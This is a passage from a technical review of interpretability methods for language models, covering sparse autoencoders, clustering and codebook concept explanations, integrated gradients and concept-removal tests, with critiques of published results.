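$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the autoencoders they use, *σ* keeps a number if it reaches a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The rows of *W*<sub>dec</sub> are the feature directions, corresponding to *V* in the general formula. Training minimises

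$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_0$$

where the last term counts the non-zero strengths and *λ* sets the price of each.

In the earlier example, "Alps" is at (4, 3), and the autoencoder has one feature for places at (4, 0) and one for negative remarks at (0, 3). If *λ* is 0.1, using both features gives a loss of 0.2, while using only the place feature leaves a squared error of 9 and gives a loss of 9.1, so the autoencoder does better with both. If *λ* is 10, the loss is 20 with both features and 19 with the place feature alone, so the explanation omits the negative remark. The explanation changes because the researcher chose a different *λ*, even though the model's vector is the same.

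The penalty can also favour the opposite mistake. A single feature at (4, 3), for places in negative remarks, would incur a penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.2. If such remarks are common and the autoencoder has spare features, it can lower its loss by learning this combined feature, which is much like a cluster.

This is one way to understand the complaint that sparse autoencoders break one idea into many pieces. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reviews earlier findings that several specific features in a large autoencoder may replace one general feature in a small one. A specific feature can also stop a general one from activating. For example, a feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Someone who looked only at the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model did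 not encode the first letter of "lion".

Codebook methods such as VQLC and CLVQ-VAE aim to avoid this splitting by using a fairly short list of codes, which also gives shorter explanations. But a longer codebook would divide ideas more finely too, so part of the difference comes from how many concepts researchers choose to extract.

### The tests of 2025

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other to make the two sets as similar as possible, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In Pythia 160M, a small model, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. In Llama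 3 8B, they shared 30% of about 131,000.

Many features found by only one autoencoder were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other autoencoder was unrelated. Longer training increased the overlap, and an older type of autoencoder was more stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the space, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

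Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend sparse features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that reappear from run to run are mostly responsible for reconstructing the vectors and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms. Groups of unstable features can still span the same small subspace in each run, just as different pairs of axes can span the same plane. In that case, the subspace is a better candidate for a unit than any individual feature.

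In a second test, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined whether sparse features are useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals). The team trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

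An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. The best single sparse feature did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Detectors that combined about 20 features were adequate for familiar kinds of prompt but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidents of the training data. When they trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original vectors, its score on new jailbreaks fell by about 0.05, so the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

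The features did help them find a flaw in the data. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team nevertheless gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this study and several others. In one of those, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting such flaws.

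Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even an autoencoder that separated a model's concepts perfectly might not produce detectors that work better on new data, so the experiment doesn't test how well autoencoders separate concepts. This seems right, and a model may also have no single concept that matches what people mean by "harmful intent", as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is stronger evidence against using sparse features as detectors than against using them to describe the model. Marks himself is happy to call sparse autoencoders a tool for "fancy clustering" with only a loose connection to the model's mechanisms.

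*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts from a published list of labels for sparse features in Gemma 2 models, so each concept supposedly had its own feature. For detection, the researchers tested how well each method identified passages that expressed the concept. For steering, they altered the model's hidden representations to make it write about the concept. A language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instructions and how fluent it was. A zero on any of these made the overall score zero.

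| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means is the average vector of passages with the concept minus the average vector of passages without it. It resembles the direction between centroids that Tigges and colleagues used, but Wu and colleagues formed the groups with labels, so the method's success is not evidence for clusters found without labels.

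Choosing features with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the published labels caused much of the poor detection. But choosing features this way did not improve steering, and simple word counts detected the concepts about as well. A feature can evidently respond to the right passages without being a good way to control what the model writes.

### The replies of 2026

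Jørgensen and Hansen think that Wu and colleagues underestimated sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching them to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these labelled features worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had in *AxBench*. Prompting was still better overall. They also screened features for their likely effect on the output, but removing this step made only a modest difference. Features that matched a tag well tended to make the model write about that topic.

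This is decent evidence that some sparse features affect the output in the way their labels suggest. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, while Wu and colleagues tested concepts fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues' harder test is closer to the situation of someone explaining the label given to a particular review, who can't choose which concepts the review contains. The comparison also lacks the partly random autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues used as a control.

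The original hope was that sparse autoencoders would list everything a model represents, but the 2026 defences claim less. Jørgensen and Hansen say that sparse autoencoders are no panacea, and Gerasimov and colleagues defend only some of the features, along with the subspaces that others form. These claims are still useful, but they make sparse features look less like the model's own vocabulary and more like another way of grouping its vectors, one that depends partly on the chosen settings, as clustering does.

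### Circles and curves

Some information fits neither a cluster nor a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. A circle suits sums such as "three days after Saturday" because adding days becomes a rotation, with Monday following Sunday.

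If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are spaced evenly around the circle, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Both have the same first coordinate, so projecting onto the first axis can't separate them. Projecting onto any other single direction has a similar problem or puts neighbouring days far apart. Seven clusters would separate the days correctly, and the arrangement of their centroids would show that the days form a cycle, though the cluster names alone would not. Engels and colleagues found the circles in GPT-2 by clustering sparse features that pointed in similar directions.

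They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did this kind of calendar arithmetic, and the answers changed accordingly. The circles therefore describe how the vectors are arranged and also affect the models' answers, at least on these tasks.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters already in the line as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Attention heads twist this curve so that the model can compare the count with the line width. Sparse features each cover a stretch of the curve. K-means would also divide it into stretches, perhaps with one cluster for lines of about 40 characters and another for lines of about 50. Either description would be accurate but incomplete, because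 it would leave out the twisting, which can only be described for the whole curve.

Curves may also help explain why autoencoders differ between runs, since there is no single correct way to divide a smooth curve into pieces. Paulo and Belrose suggest that if some features are truly non-linear, autoencoders with different starting weights could approximate them with different sets of straight directions.

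### Deriving the unit from theory

So far, researchers have chosen a type of unit and then looked for it. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, instead try to derive the unit from how language models learn. They assume that hidden concepts, such as tense or sentiment, generate both the text so far and the next token. Each concept *z*<sub>i</sub> has a fixed set of possible values, such as past and present. Under certain conditions, they prove that a model trained to predict the next token will have representations of approximately this form:

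$$f(x) \approx M\,\big[\log p(z_1\mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_\ell\mid x)\big] + b$$

Here *p*(*z*<sub>i</sub> | *x*) is the probabilities of the concept's values given the text *x*. The matrix *M* linearly combines their logarithms, so the natural unit is the logarithm of a probability. If a review is 99% likely to be positive, the logarithm is log 0.99 ≈ −0.01 for "positive" and log 0.01 ≈ −4.6 for "negative".

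In a sparse autoencoder, a value near zero indicates that a feature is absent, but here it indicates near certainty that the concept is present. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the sparsity penalty after converting the values back to something like probabilities. They also argue, though not conclusively, that the encoder may not need a non-linear function such as ReLU. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests, also inconclusively, that a non-linear step from vectors to concepts, which K-means and NMF both have, may be essential for extracting concepts well.

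To test the method, Liu and colleagues used pairs of texts that differ in a single concept and trained a classifier to estimate each concept's log probability. Their components correlated with these estimates at about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. However, they derived the estimates from the same theorem, so the test is partly circular. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, their method often scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. It also scored higher on nearly all of eight other datasets, which tested it on unfamiliar kinds of text.

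The theorem assumes that the text leaves almost no doubt about its concepts, which is questionable for a review that praises and criticises the same film. The formula describes the final representation, from which the model predicts the next token, so it doesn't directly cover earlier layers or a BERT fine-tuned to classify reviews. Liu and colleagues derive their unit from theory, but they still have to assume sparsity to find it, because many different mixtures could produce the same representations.

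### From the unit to the decision

The choice of unit determines which explanations a researcher can express and test. Suppose an output layer scores how positive a review is by taking the dot product of its classification vector with (0, −1), so only the second coordinate affects the score. If the classification vector is (4, 3), combining the place and the complaint as before, the score is −3.

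With separate directions, the researcher can remove one property at a time. Subtracting the place direction (4, 0) leaves the score at −3, and subtracting the negative direction (0, 3) raises it to 0, so the review's label depends on the complaint and not on the place. With clusters, the researcher would subtract the centroid (4, 1.5), which raises the score to −1.5. Although the place had no effect, a researcher who had named the cluster "place names" would naturally conclude that mentioning a place had made the review negative.

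Directions are the right unit in this example because the network uses the two properties separately. If a network responded only when a place and a complaint occurred together, the combined cluster might be the better unit. Determining which kind of network produced the vectors requires an intervention, because their arrangement isn't enough to distinguish the two.

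## Using clusters to explain a single prediction

To explain a prediction with clusters, researchers must identify which parts of the text mattered and which clusters those parts belong to. In *NxPlain*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2023) described a web tool that does both. They point out that clustering can show what a model has learned but not whether it uses that knowledge. Attribution scores each input word by its contribution to the output, but it shows the user only words, not the concepts behind them. NxPlain finds the words with the highest attribution and displays clusters that contain them in similar contexts. In one example sentence, the highest-scoring word was "captures", which belonged to a cluster of positive verbs, and Dalvi and colleagues concluded that the model had used this concept to make its prediction.

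Yu and colleagues published LACOAT a year later. It follows the same plan, but adds a trained classifier to place new words in clusters and a language model to describe the result.

### LACOAT step by step

LACOAT could be used to explain how a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews classifies the review "The plot is thin, but the ending moved me." It first clusters vectors from 13,878 training sentences, one layer at a time, with Ward's method. It drops words that occur fewer than five times, keeps up to 20 random occurrences of each remaining word, and forms 400 clusters. It also keeps every sentence's classification vector and treats it as another word, so a cluster can contain words, whole sentences or both.

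Next, LACOAT picks out the tokens that mattered most to this prediction. It uses integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input number changes, but the gradient at the actual input can be misleading. Suppose an output equals *x* until *x* reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would have been 0 without *x*. Integrated gradients starts instead from a baseline *x′*, an input that stands for the absence of information, and collects the gradients along a straight line to the real input:

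$$\text{IntGrad}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest. It averages 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. The attributions always add up in this way, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IntGrad}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

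*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists another property, implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. This is reasonable for scores about inputs, but it means the scores can't show which of two procedures a network follows when both give the same outputs.

LACOAT uses a vector of zeros as the baseline and approximates the integral in 500 steps. It then keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together make up half of the total attribution. If "moved" had 40% of the total, "but" 20% and "thin" 15%, it would keep "moved" and "but".

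LACOAT uses logistic regression to assign the vector of "moved" to a cluster. This classifier works like BERT's output layer, except that it has one weight vector for each of the 400 clusters instead of one for each label. Yu and colleagues trained it on the clustered vectors, using each vector's cluster number as the correct answer. It might assign "moved" to the cluster that contains "touched" and "stirred".

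Finally, LACOAT sends ChatGPT the review and the cluster's words and asks for the most prominent relation between them. If the cluster consists of classification vectors, LACOAT sends five randomly chosen sentences instead of words. The prompt leaves out the model's prediction and the true label to avoid biasing the description.

Yu and colleagues can repeat the procedure at every layer. For one negative review, the top word's cluster at the start of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, contained comparative and superlative adjectives, both favourable and unfavourable. At layer 6, the top word's cluster contained negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, the top token was the classification token, and its cluster consisted of whole sentences. Yu and colleagues consider the last layer the most informative and base most of their evaluation on it.

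### One word with several facets

The best reason to add clusters to attribution is that the same word can matter for different reasons. Suppose attribution identifies "immigrant" as the most important word in a hate-speech detector's prediction. *NxPlain* points out that a model might group the word with "resident" and "non-immigrant", or with "alien" and "illegal". The attribution score would be the same in either case, but someone checking the detector for bias would want to know which grouping it uses.

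Garg and colleagues found similar differences within one model when they applied their codebook method, CLVQ-VAE, to RoBERTa. In a review that called a film neither a serious thriller nor "comic entertainment", the method assigned "entertainment" to a code with 91% of its tokens from negative reviews. In a review that praised Tarantino's "over-the-top entertainment", it assigned the word to a code with 97% of its tokens from positive reviews. For about 76% of the content words they examined, the most common code differed between positive and negative reviews. They don't report how often this would happen by chance, and some of the differences are probably accidental because they included words with as few as ten occurrences. Still, context clearly affects which code a word gets, and you couldn't see this from a list of important words.

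It is less clear that these are facets of the *word*. Because attention mixes in information from other words, the vector for "entertainment" may simply contain the review's overall sentiment. The code would then indicate how the model will label the review, but little about how it represents the meaning of "entertainment".

### Fine-tuning sorts clusters by label

This is a realistic worry, because fine-tuning rearranges the upper layers around the labels. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues clustered the vectors of BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning (*On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, 2022). They counted a cluster as positive if at least 95% of its words came from sentences labelled positive, and likewise for the other labels. Before fine-tuning on sentiment, they found only neutral clusters at every layer. Afterwards, many clusters in the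 upper layers were positive or negative, while the lower layers kept more of their general-purpose clusters. In ALBERT the change began as early as layer 3, perhaps because ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so fine-tuning can't adjust the top layers separately.

At the same time, grammatical clusters became rarer in the upper layers. In the final layers of the sentiment model, fewer than 5% of BERT's clusters matched a part of speech. When Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech instead, more than 80% did. The clusters in the final layers seem to reflect the task the model was last trained on.

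They then placed words from the polarised clusters, one at a time, in front of a sentence to test whether the prediction changed. For the five most effective clusters of each kind, words from positive clusters turned 41% to 45% of BERT's negative predictions positive, and words from negative clusters had about the same effect in reverse. The rates for ALBERT were between 69% and 77%. In hate-speech detection, words from toxic clusters changed up to 91.5% of ALBERT's non-toxic predictions, but words from non-toxic clusters never changed a toxic one.

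Durrani and colleagues conclude that the models are fragile and rely heavily on individual words. The sentiment results support this, since one extra word should rarely outweigh a whole sentence. The hate-speech results are weaker evidence because a good detector would show the same asymmetry. Putting a slur in front of a harmless comment may make it harmful, but adding a polite word to an abusive comment doesn't make it acceptable. The experiment also has no comparison with words from an ordinary list of positive and negative terms, so we can't tell whether clustering found anything that such a list would have missed.

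### When the cluster restates the prediction

Yu and colleagues evaluated LACOAT's modules separately. They called a cluster class-pure if more than 90% of its members came from sentences with the same label. These are their results for sentiment in the final layer, where Llama 2 is the 7-billion-weight chat version, used without fine-tuning:

| Model | Class-pure clusters | Top vector lies in a cluster of the predicted label | New vector assigned to the right cluster |
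|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78% | 99% | 68% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 99% | 71% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 94% | 99% | 55% |
| Llama 2 | 67% | 71% | 66% |

At the final layer, LACOAT always chooses the classification token, whatever the review says. BERT's output layer reads only that token's vector, so the other tokens' final vectors always get an attribution of zero. The paper takes the 99% figures, measured on training data, as confirmation that LACOAT selects the right vectors, but LACOAT could not have selected any others at this layer.

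For the final layer, the explanation is then that the review's classification vector lies among those of other positive reviews. The output layer labels a review positive when this same vector is on the positive side of its boundary, so the explanation largely restates the prediction. It doesn't explain how the earlier layers put the vector there. Suppose a model had learned to recognise positive reviews by their exclamation marks, which happened to be more common in the positive training examples. Fine-tuning would still separate its classification vectors by label. The clusters would be full of praise because positive reviews contain praise, and a reader could easily overlook the exclamation marks.

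LACOAT's clusters could add information to the label because they are much finer than the labels. RoBERTa's final layer has 126 positive clusters, and one might contain praise for the actors while another contains praise for the ending. For one positive review, ChatGPT described the cluster as praise for various aspects of a film and its actors.

The finer detail is less reliable. In BERT's final layer, the mapping classifier put 32% of held-out vectors in the wrong cluster. The right cluster was among its top five predictions 94% of the time, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the final clusters lie too close together to tell apart easily. Most clusters are class-pure, so many of the wrong clusters probably still have the right label. A user can therefore probably trust that the displayed sentences have the predicted sentiment, but should be much less confident that they share a more specific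 theme with the review. To show that the theme mattered, researchers would also need to change it, for example by replacing the praise for the actors with praise for the music, and check whether the prediction changed as expected.

The count of class-pure clusters can also be high for uninteresting reasons. Before Llama 2's first layer, 399 of the 400 clusters were class-pure, although the model had not yet processed anything. LACOAT uses the last token of the prompt as Llama 2's classification token, and if every prompt ends the same way, that token's starting vector is the same for every review. The algorithm still had to return 400 clusters, so it probably put nearly all the reviews in one large cluster and single reviews in the others, which are class-pure because they contain only one review.

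### From an important token to an important concept

Explanations from earlier layers are less likely to restate the label. At BERT's layer 6, only 57 of the 400 clusters were class-pure, so a cluster of "moved", "touched" and "stirred" would be a more informative explanation. But inferring the concept from the token is less reliable at that layer. Even if attribution shows that the vector of "moved" contributed to the label, the vector also encodes tense, grammar and other properties, and the cluster may reflect one that did not affect the prediction.

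The "Alps" example from the previous section shows how this can go wrong. The vector was (4, 3), with the place in the first coordinate and the complaint in the second, and the score for "positive" was minus the second coordinate. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the first coordinate 4 × 0 = 0 and the second 3 × (−1) = −3, so the complaint accounts for all of the attribution. LACOAT uses a single score for each token, so it combines the two. It correctly identifies "Alps" as important and then looks up its cluster. If that cluster contains place names, the user will wrongly blame the place, because the combined score no longer shows which coordinate the attribution came from.

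A researcher could check whether a cluster explains why a token mattered by comparing the directions in the token's vector that receive high attribution with the directions that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. If they differ, the cluster probably isn't the reason the token mattered. Even if they match, the researcher would still need an intervention to confirm the explanation, because attribution depends on a baseline and a path that the researcher chose.

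### Can clusters expose a wrong prediction?

Yu and colleagues give several examples in which the cluster casts doubt on a prediction. BERT labeled one negative review positive, and the sentences in its cluster were mixed in sentiment. In one, a film "manages to charm", and in another, a film never quite lived up to its promise. ChatGPT found no clear relation between the sentences. In a part-of-speech example, the model labeled "deputy" a noun when it was an adjective, and its cluster contained both nouns and adjectives. ChatGPT described all the words as nouns, so the word list was more useful here than the description.

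A mixed cluster is a reasonable warning sign because the vector may be close to the decision boundary, where mistakes are more likely. But the model's probability might give the same warning with much less computation, and the study doesn't compare the two.

Clusters can also help people find labelling errors in the data. One review was labelled positive, although it criticised the film at length and its cluster contained similar criticism. Yu and colleagues found that many of the model's apparent mistakes were labelling errors like this one. A person can read the review and correct the label without knowing how the model reached its answer.

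Explaining *why* a model made a mistake is harder. *Facilitating Audits of Language Models* (Garg, Yu and Sajjad) describes a review that RoBERTa labelled negative, although the review praised Lloyd Bridges for a "decent imitation" of Marlon Brando's character in *The Godfather*. The word cloud for the most important token contained "fake", "parody", "ripped" and "imitation". According to the paper, the concept "reveals both the mistake and its cause". That hypothesis is plausible and easy to test. If the model took "imitation" as criticism, replacing the word with "portrayal" should make the label positive, and other reviews that praise impersonations should tend to get the same wrong label. The paper reports neither test for this example.

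Yu and colleagues edited the review that BERT had misclassified, replacing "laughing" with "kidding". The prediction became correct, and the review moved to a cluster whose sentences all expressed negative opinions. (Their appendix reverses the labels and says that the review was positive.) The edit shows that "laughing" affected the prediction. The change of cluster adds little, because final-layer clusters almost always match the predicted label, so the cluster would have changed no matter what caused the prediction to change.

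### What the human studies measured

In the main human study of LACOAT, four annotators judged explanations for 50 examples, of which the model had classified 28 correctly. (The appendix describes 100 examples and three annotators, but the reported answers add up to 50.) The table gives the majority answers:

| Question | All 50 | 28 correct predictions | 22 wrong predictions | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
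| Is the cluster related to the input? | 48 | 28 | 20 | 0.35 |
| Does the cluster help explain the prediction? | 44 | 27 | 17 | 0.41 |
| Does ChatGPT's description help? | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Is the description accurate? | 22 | 17 | 5 | 0.47 |
| Is the description relevant to the task? | 23 | 17 | 6 | 0.80 |

Yu and colleagues compared each annotator with the consolidated answer, so these kappas are probably a little too high.

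The annotators clearly found the clusters more useful than the descriptions, but they could also see the prediction. Someone who knows that the model predicted "positive" and then reads five favourable sentences will feel that the prediction makes sense, whether or not the model relied on anything those sentences have in common. The study therefore measured plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human ratings as evidence of faithfulness applies to it.

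Yu and colleagues also asked four people to rate LACOAT, integrated gradients and COCKATIEL, another concept-based method, on 100 examples. LACOAT's average rating was equal to or higher than those of both other methods on 89% of the examples. The comparison gave LACOAT an advantage, because its explanations covered three layers while the others covered one. Agreement between each annotator and the combined ranking was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37.

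Garg and colleagues used a better design, in which annotators saw only a word cloud and had to guess what the model had predicted. Fourteen people each judged clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews, about half of which the model had classified correctly. They guessed the model's prediction 78% of the time with clouds from CLVQ-VAE and 54% of the time with clouds from hierarchical clustering. Random guessing between the two labels would succeed about half the time, so the hierarchical clusters were barely informative. Agreement was also higher with CLVQ-VAE, with a kappa of 0.86 compared with 0.59.

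The 266 judgments for each method cover only 19 sentences. Since the annotators mostly agreed, the result amounts to roughly 15 readable clouds out of 19 for one method and 10 for the other. The choice of layer probably also hurt the clustering method. Its clouds came from layer 8 of RoBERTa, where Yu and colleagues had found that only 35% of clusters were class-pure, compared with 95% in the last layer. CLVQ-VAE also starts from layer 8, but it learns its codes by predicting layer 12, which encourages the codes to keep information about the label.

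Even a perfect score would not show that the model used the words in the cloud. A program that knew only the model's output could print random words of praise for "positive" and random insults for "negative". People would recover nearly every prediction from these lists, though the lists would contain no information about how the model reached them. Garg and colleagues argue that because annotators also recovered wrong predictions, the clouds reflect the model's internal logic, including its mistakes. But people would recover wrong predictions from the program's lists too. The experiment shows that people can usually infer the predicted label from CLVQ-VAE's clouds, but it does not show what led the model to predict that label.

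They also had four language models rate the concepts from 1 to 3. Concepts from CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89 and those from clustering averaged 1.68. They gave the models the predicted label and asked how well a concept would support it, so these ratings measure plausibility too.

### A description for any label

When Yu and colleagues tried including the predicted label in the prompt, ChatGPT connected the review and cluster to that label whether or not it was correct. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show how the model arrived at it, but ChatGPT had no access to the model's computation. If ChatGPT can connect the same review and cluster to either label, its account isn't evidence for why the model chose one of them.

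Leaving out the label, as LACOAT does, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because five sentences from a class-pure cluster usually make the label obvious. It also made the descriptions less useful for wrong predictions, where people most needed them. In these cases, ChatGPT mostly answered that the sentences were unrelated, and the annotators found its description helpful in only one of the 22. Yu and colleagues suggest using several language models to check one another. This might produce better descriptions of the clusters, but those models would also have only the words and sentences to work from, not the computation.

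### Tasks and models outside the evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that choose among a few fixed labels, such as positive and negative, toxic and non-toxic, or four news topics. Part-of-speech tagging has more labels but is still classification. The models are also small or old by current standards, and the largest has about seven billion weights. A chatbot makes a separate prediction for every token it writes, and these studies don't test whether clusters help explain such a sequence of predictions.

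Even on classification, the results were weaker for Llama 2 than for the fine-tuned models. In toxicity detection, only 44% of its top vectors were in a final-layer cluster of the predicted label, compared with about 99% for BERT. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of getting a chat model to answer with a single label, and partly to its safety filter, which blocked many of the offensive comments the model was supposed to classify. They also found that clusters lost coherence with fewer than 1,000 training examples.

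The explanations are also less clear when a model has to combine several sentences. In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Durrani and colleagues found no clusters that lined up with these labels. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, 82% of RoBERTa's final clusters were class-pure on this task, but none of BERT's 400 were. Yu and colleagues suggest that BERT may have failed to capture the task, but it answered 84% of the test questions correctly, about four percentage points fewer than RoBERTa. BERT's final vectors must therefore contain most of the information its output layer needs to choose the label, even though Ward's method doesn't group them into class-pure clusters.

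## What changes when a concept is removed

Researchers test whether a cluster helped produce a prediction by removing its vector from a hidden representation and seeing what changes. (Amnesic probing similarly removes properties that researchers choose in advance.) The LACOAT, VQLC and CLVQ-VAE papers all include such a test and rely on it to claim that their concepts are faithful to the model. The tests differ in how they remove the vector, which layer they remove it from, and whether they measure the model's own output.

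### Two ways to remove a vector

The simpler operation subtracts a cluster's centroid *c* from the hidden representation *h*:

$$h' = h - c$$

Projection removes only as much of a concept vector *v* as *h* contains:

$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

The fraction is the number of copies of *v* that fit into *h* along *v*'s direction. Projection removes that many copies and leaves a vector at right angles to *v*. If *h* is (4, 3) and *v* is (2, 0), the fraction is 8/4 = 2, so projection removes (4, 0) and leaves (0, 3). Subtraction would leave (2, 3). Doubling the length of *v* would change the result of subtraction but not of projection.

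Both operations remove the concept along with everything else its vector contains. A cluster's centroid keeps whatever the reviews in the cluster have in common, including what they share with every other review in the dataset.

### What the three studies measured

In 2024, Yu and colleagues tested LACOAT by subtracting the centroid of the cluster it had chosen as the explanation for each text from RoBERTa's final classification vector for that text. The model's output layer then predicted the label again from the changed vector. As a control, they repeated the test with five random vectors of the same length and averaged the results.

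| Task | Labels flipped by the centroid | Labels flipped by random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | 8.83% | 0.55% |

Reported accuracy also fell, from 96.31% to 55.91% for sentiment. The accuracy figures are a little less reliable than the flip rates. With two labels, accuracy can't change by more than the share of labels that flip, yet the random vectors flipped 0.14% of the sentiment labels and lowered accuracy by 0.22 points. The original accuracies are identical to those in the paper's fine-tuning results, so the altered runs may have used a different sample of texts.

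In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested VQLC with projection. They too altered the final classification vector, and they measured the model's own output in two ways. This table shows the average change in the model's confidence, with the share of flipped labels in brackets:

| Model | Film reviews | Toxicity | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.493 (45.6%) | 0.466 (43.6%) | 0.726 (87.5%) |
| BERT | 0.495 (48.0%) | 0.479 (49.8%) | 0.749 (87.9%) |
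| Llama 2 | 0.060 (36.9%) | 0.123 (13.6%) | 0.028 (35.4%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.090 (8.3%) | 0.168 (15.8%) | 0.195 (19.6%) |

Removing a concept changed Llama 2's confidence on film reviews by only 0.06 on average, but it flipped more than a third of the labels. This could happen if the leading labels were almost equally probable to begin with, or if the model's probability was spread over many possible next words. A removal can therefore have a large effect even when confidence changes little.

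VQLC's concept vectors don't lie in quite the same space as the model's own vectors, so the direction that Yu and colleagues project out may not stand for the same concept in the hidden representation.

To test CLVQ-VAE, Garg and colleagues found the code assigned to each text's most important token and projected that code out of the classification vector at layer 8. They then gave the altered vector to a two-layer probe that they had trained to predict the labels from unaltered vectors. They did not measure the model's own output. RoBERTa and BERT each have four more layers after layer 8, which never received the altered vector. For Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, they used later layers, and used the average of all the token vectors instead of the classification vector.

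These are some of the probe's accuracies. In the fourth column, the researchers removed codes that the method had assigned to other tokens:

| Model and task | Nothing removed | Assigned code | Other codes | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8% | 5.9% | 62.0% | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | 91.2% | 61.3% | 88.9% | 91.2% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 72.8% | 9.9% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
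| BERT, film reviews | 82.5% | 53.1% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5, film reviews | 87.3% | 61.1% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5, news topics | 88.8% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 88.8% |
| Llama 2, film reviews | 90.5% | 78.5% | not tested | 90.4% |

The paper's headline figure, a relative drop of 93%, comes from the first row, where accuracy falls from 87.8% to 5.9%. In an article for the Mila research institute, *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, Garg and colleagues describe this as a drop in "model accuracy", although it was the probe's accuracy that fell. They say that it amounts to "proving that this concept was the main trigger for the model's reasoning". A probe's errors can't prove this, because the probe is a different network from the model. But LACOAT and VQLC measure the model's own output, so the claim is still worth testing on the assumption that the probe and the model behave alike.

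### Removing most of the vector

In an invented example, a classifier labels a review positive if the second coordinate of its vector is above zero. The first coordinate is about 10 for every review and has no effect on the label. One positive review has the vector *h* = (10, 1).

Suppose the review is at (10, 1) and belongs to a cluster with its centroid at (10, 1.5). Subtracting the centroid leaves (0, −0.5), so the label flips to negative. If the centroid were at (10, 0.5), the result would be (0, 0.5), and the label would stay positive. Both clusters could have the same name and consist entirely of positive reviews. Whether the label flips depends only on which is further from the decision boundary, the review or the centroid.

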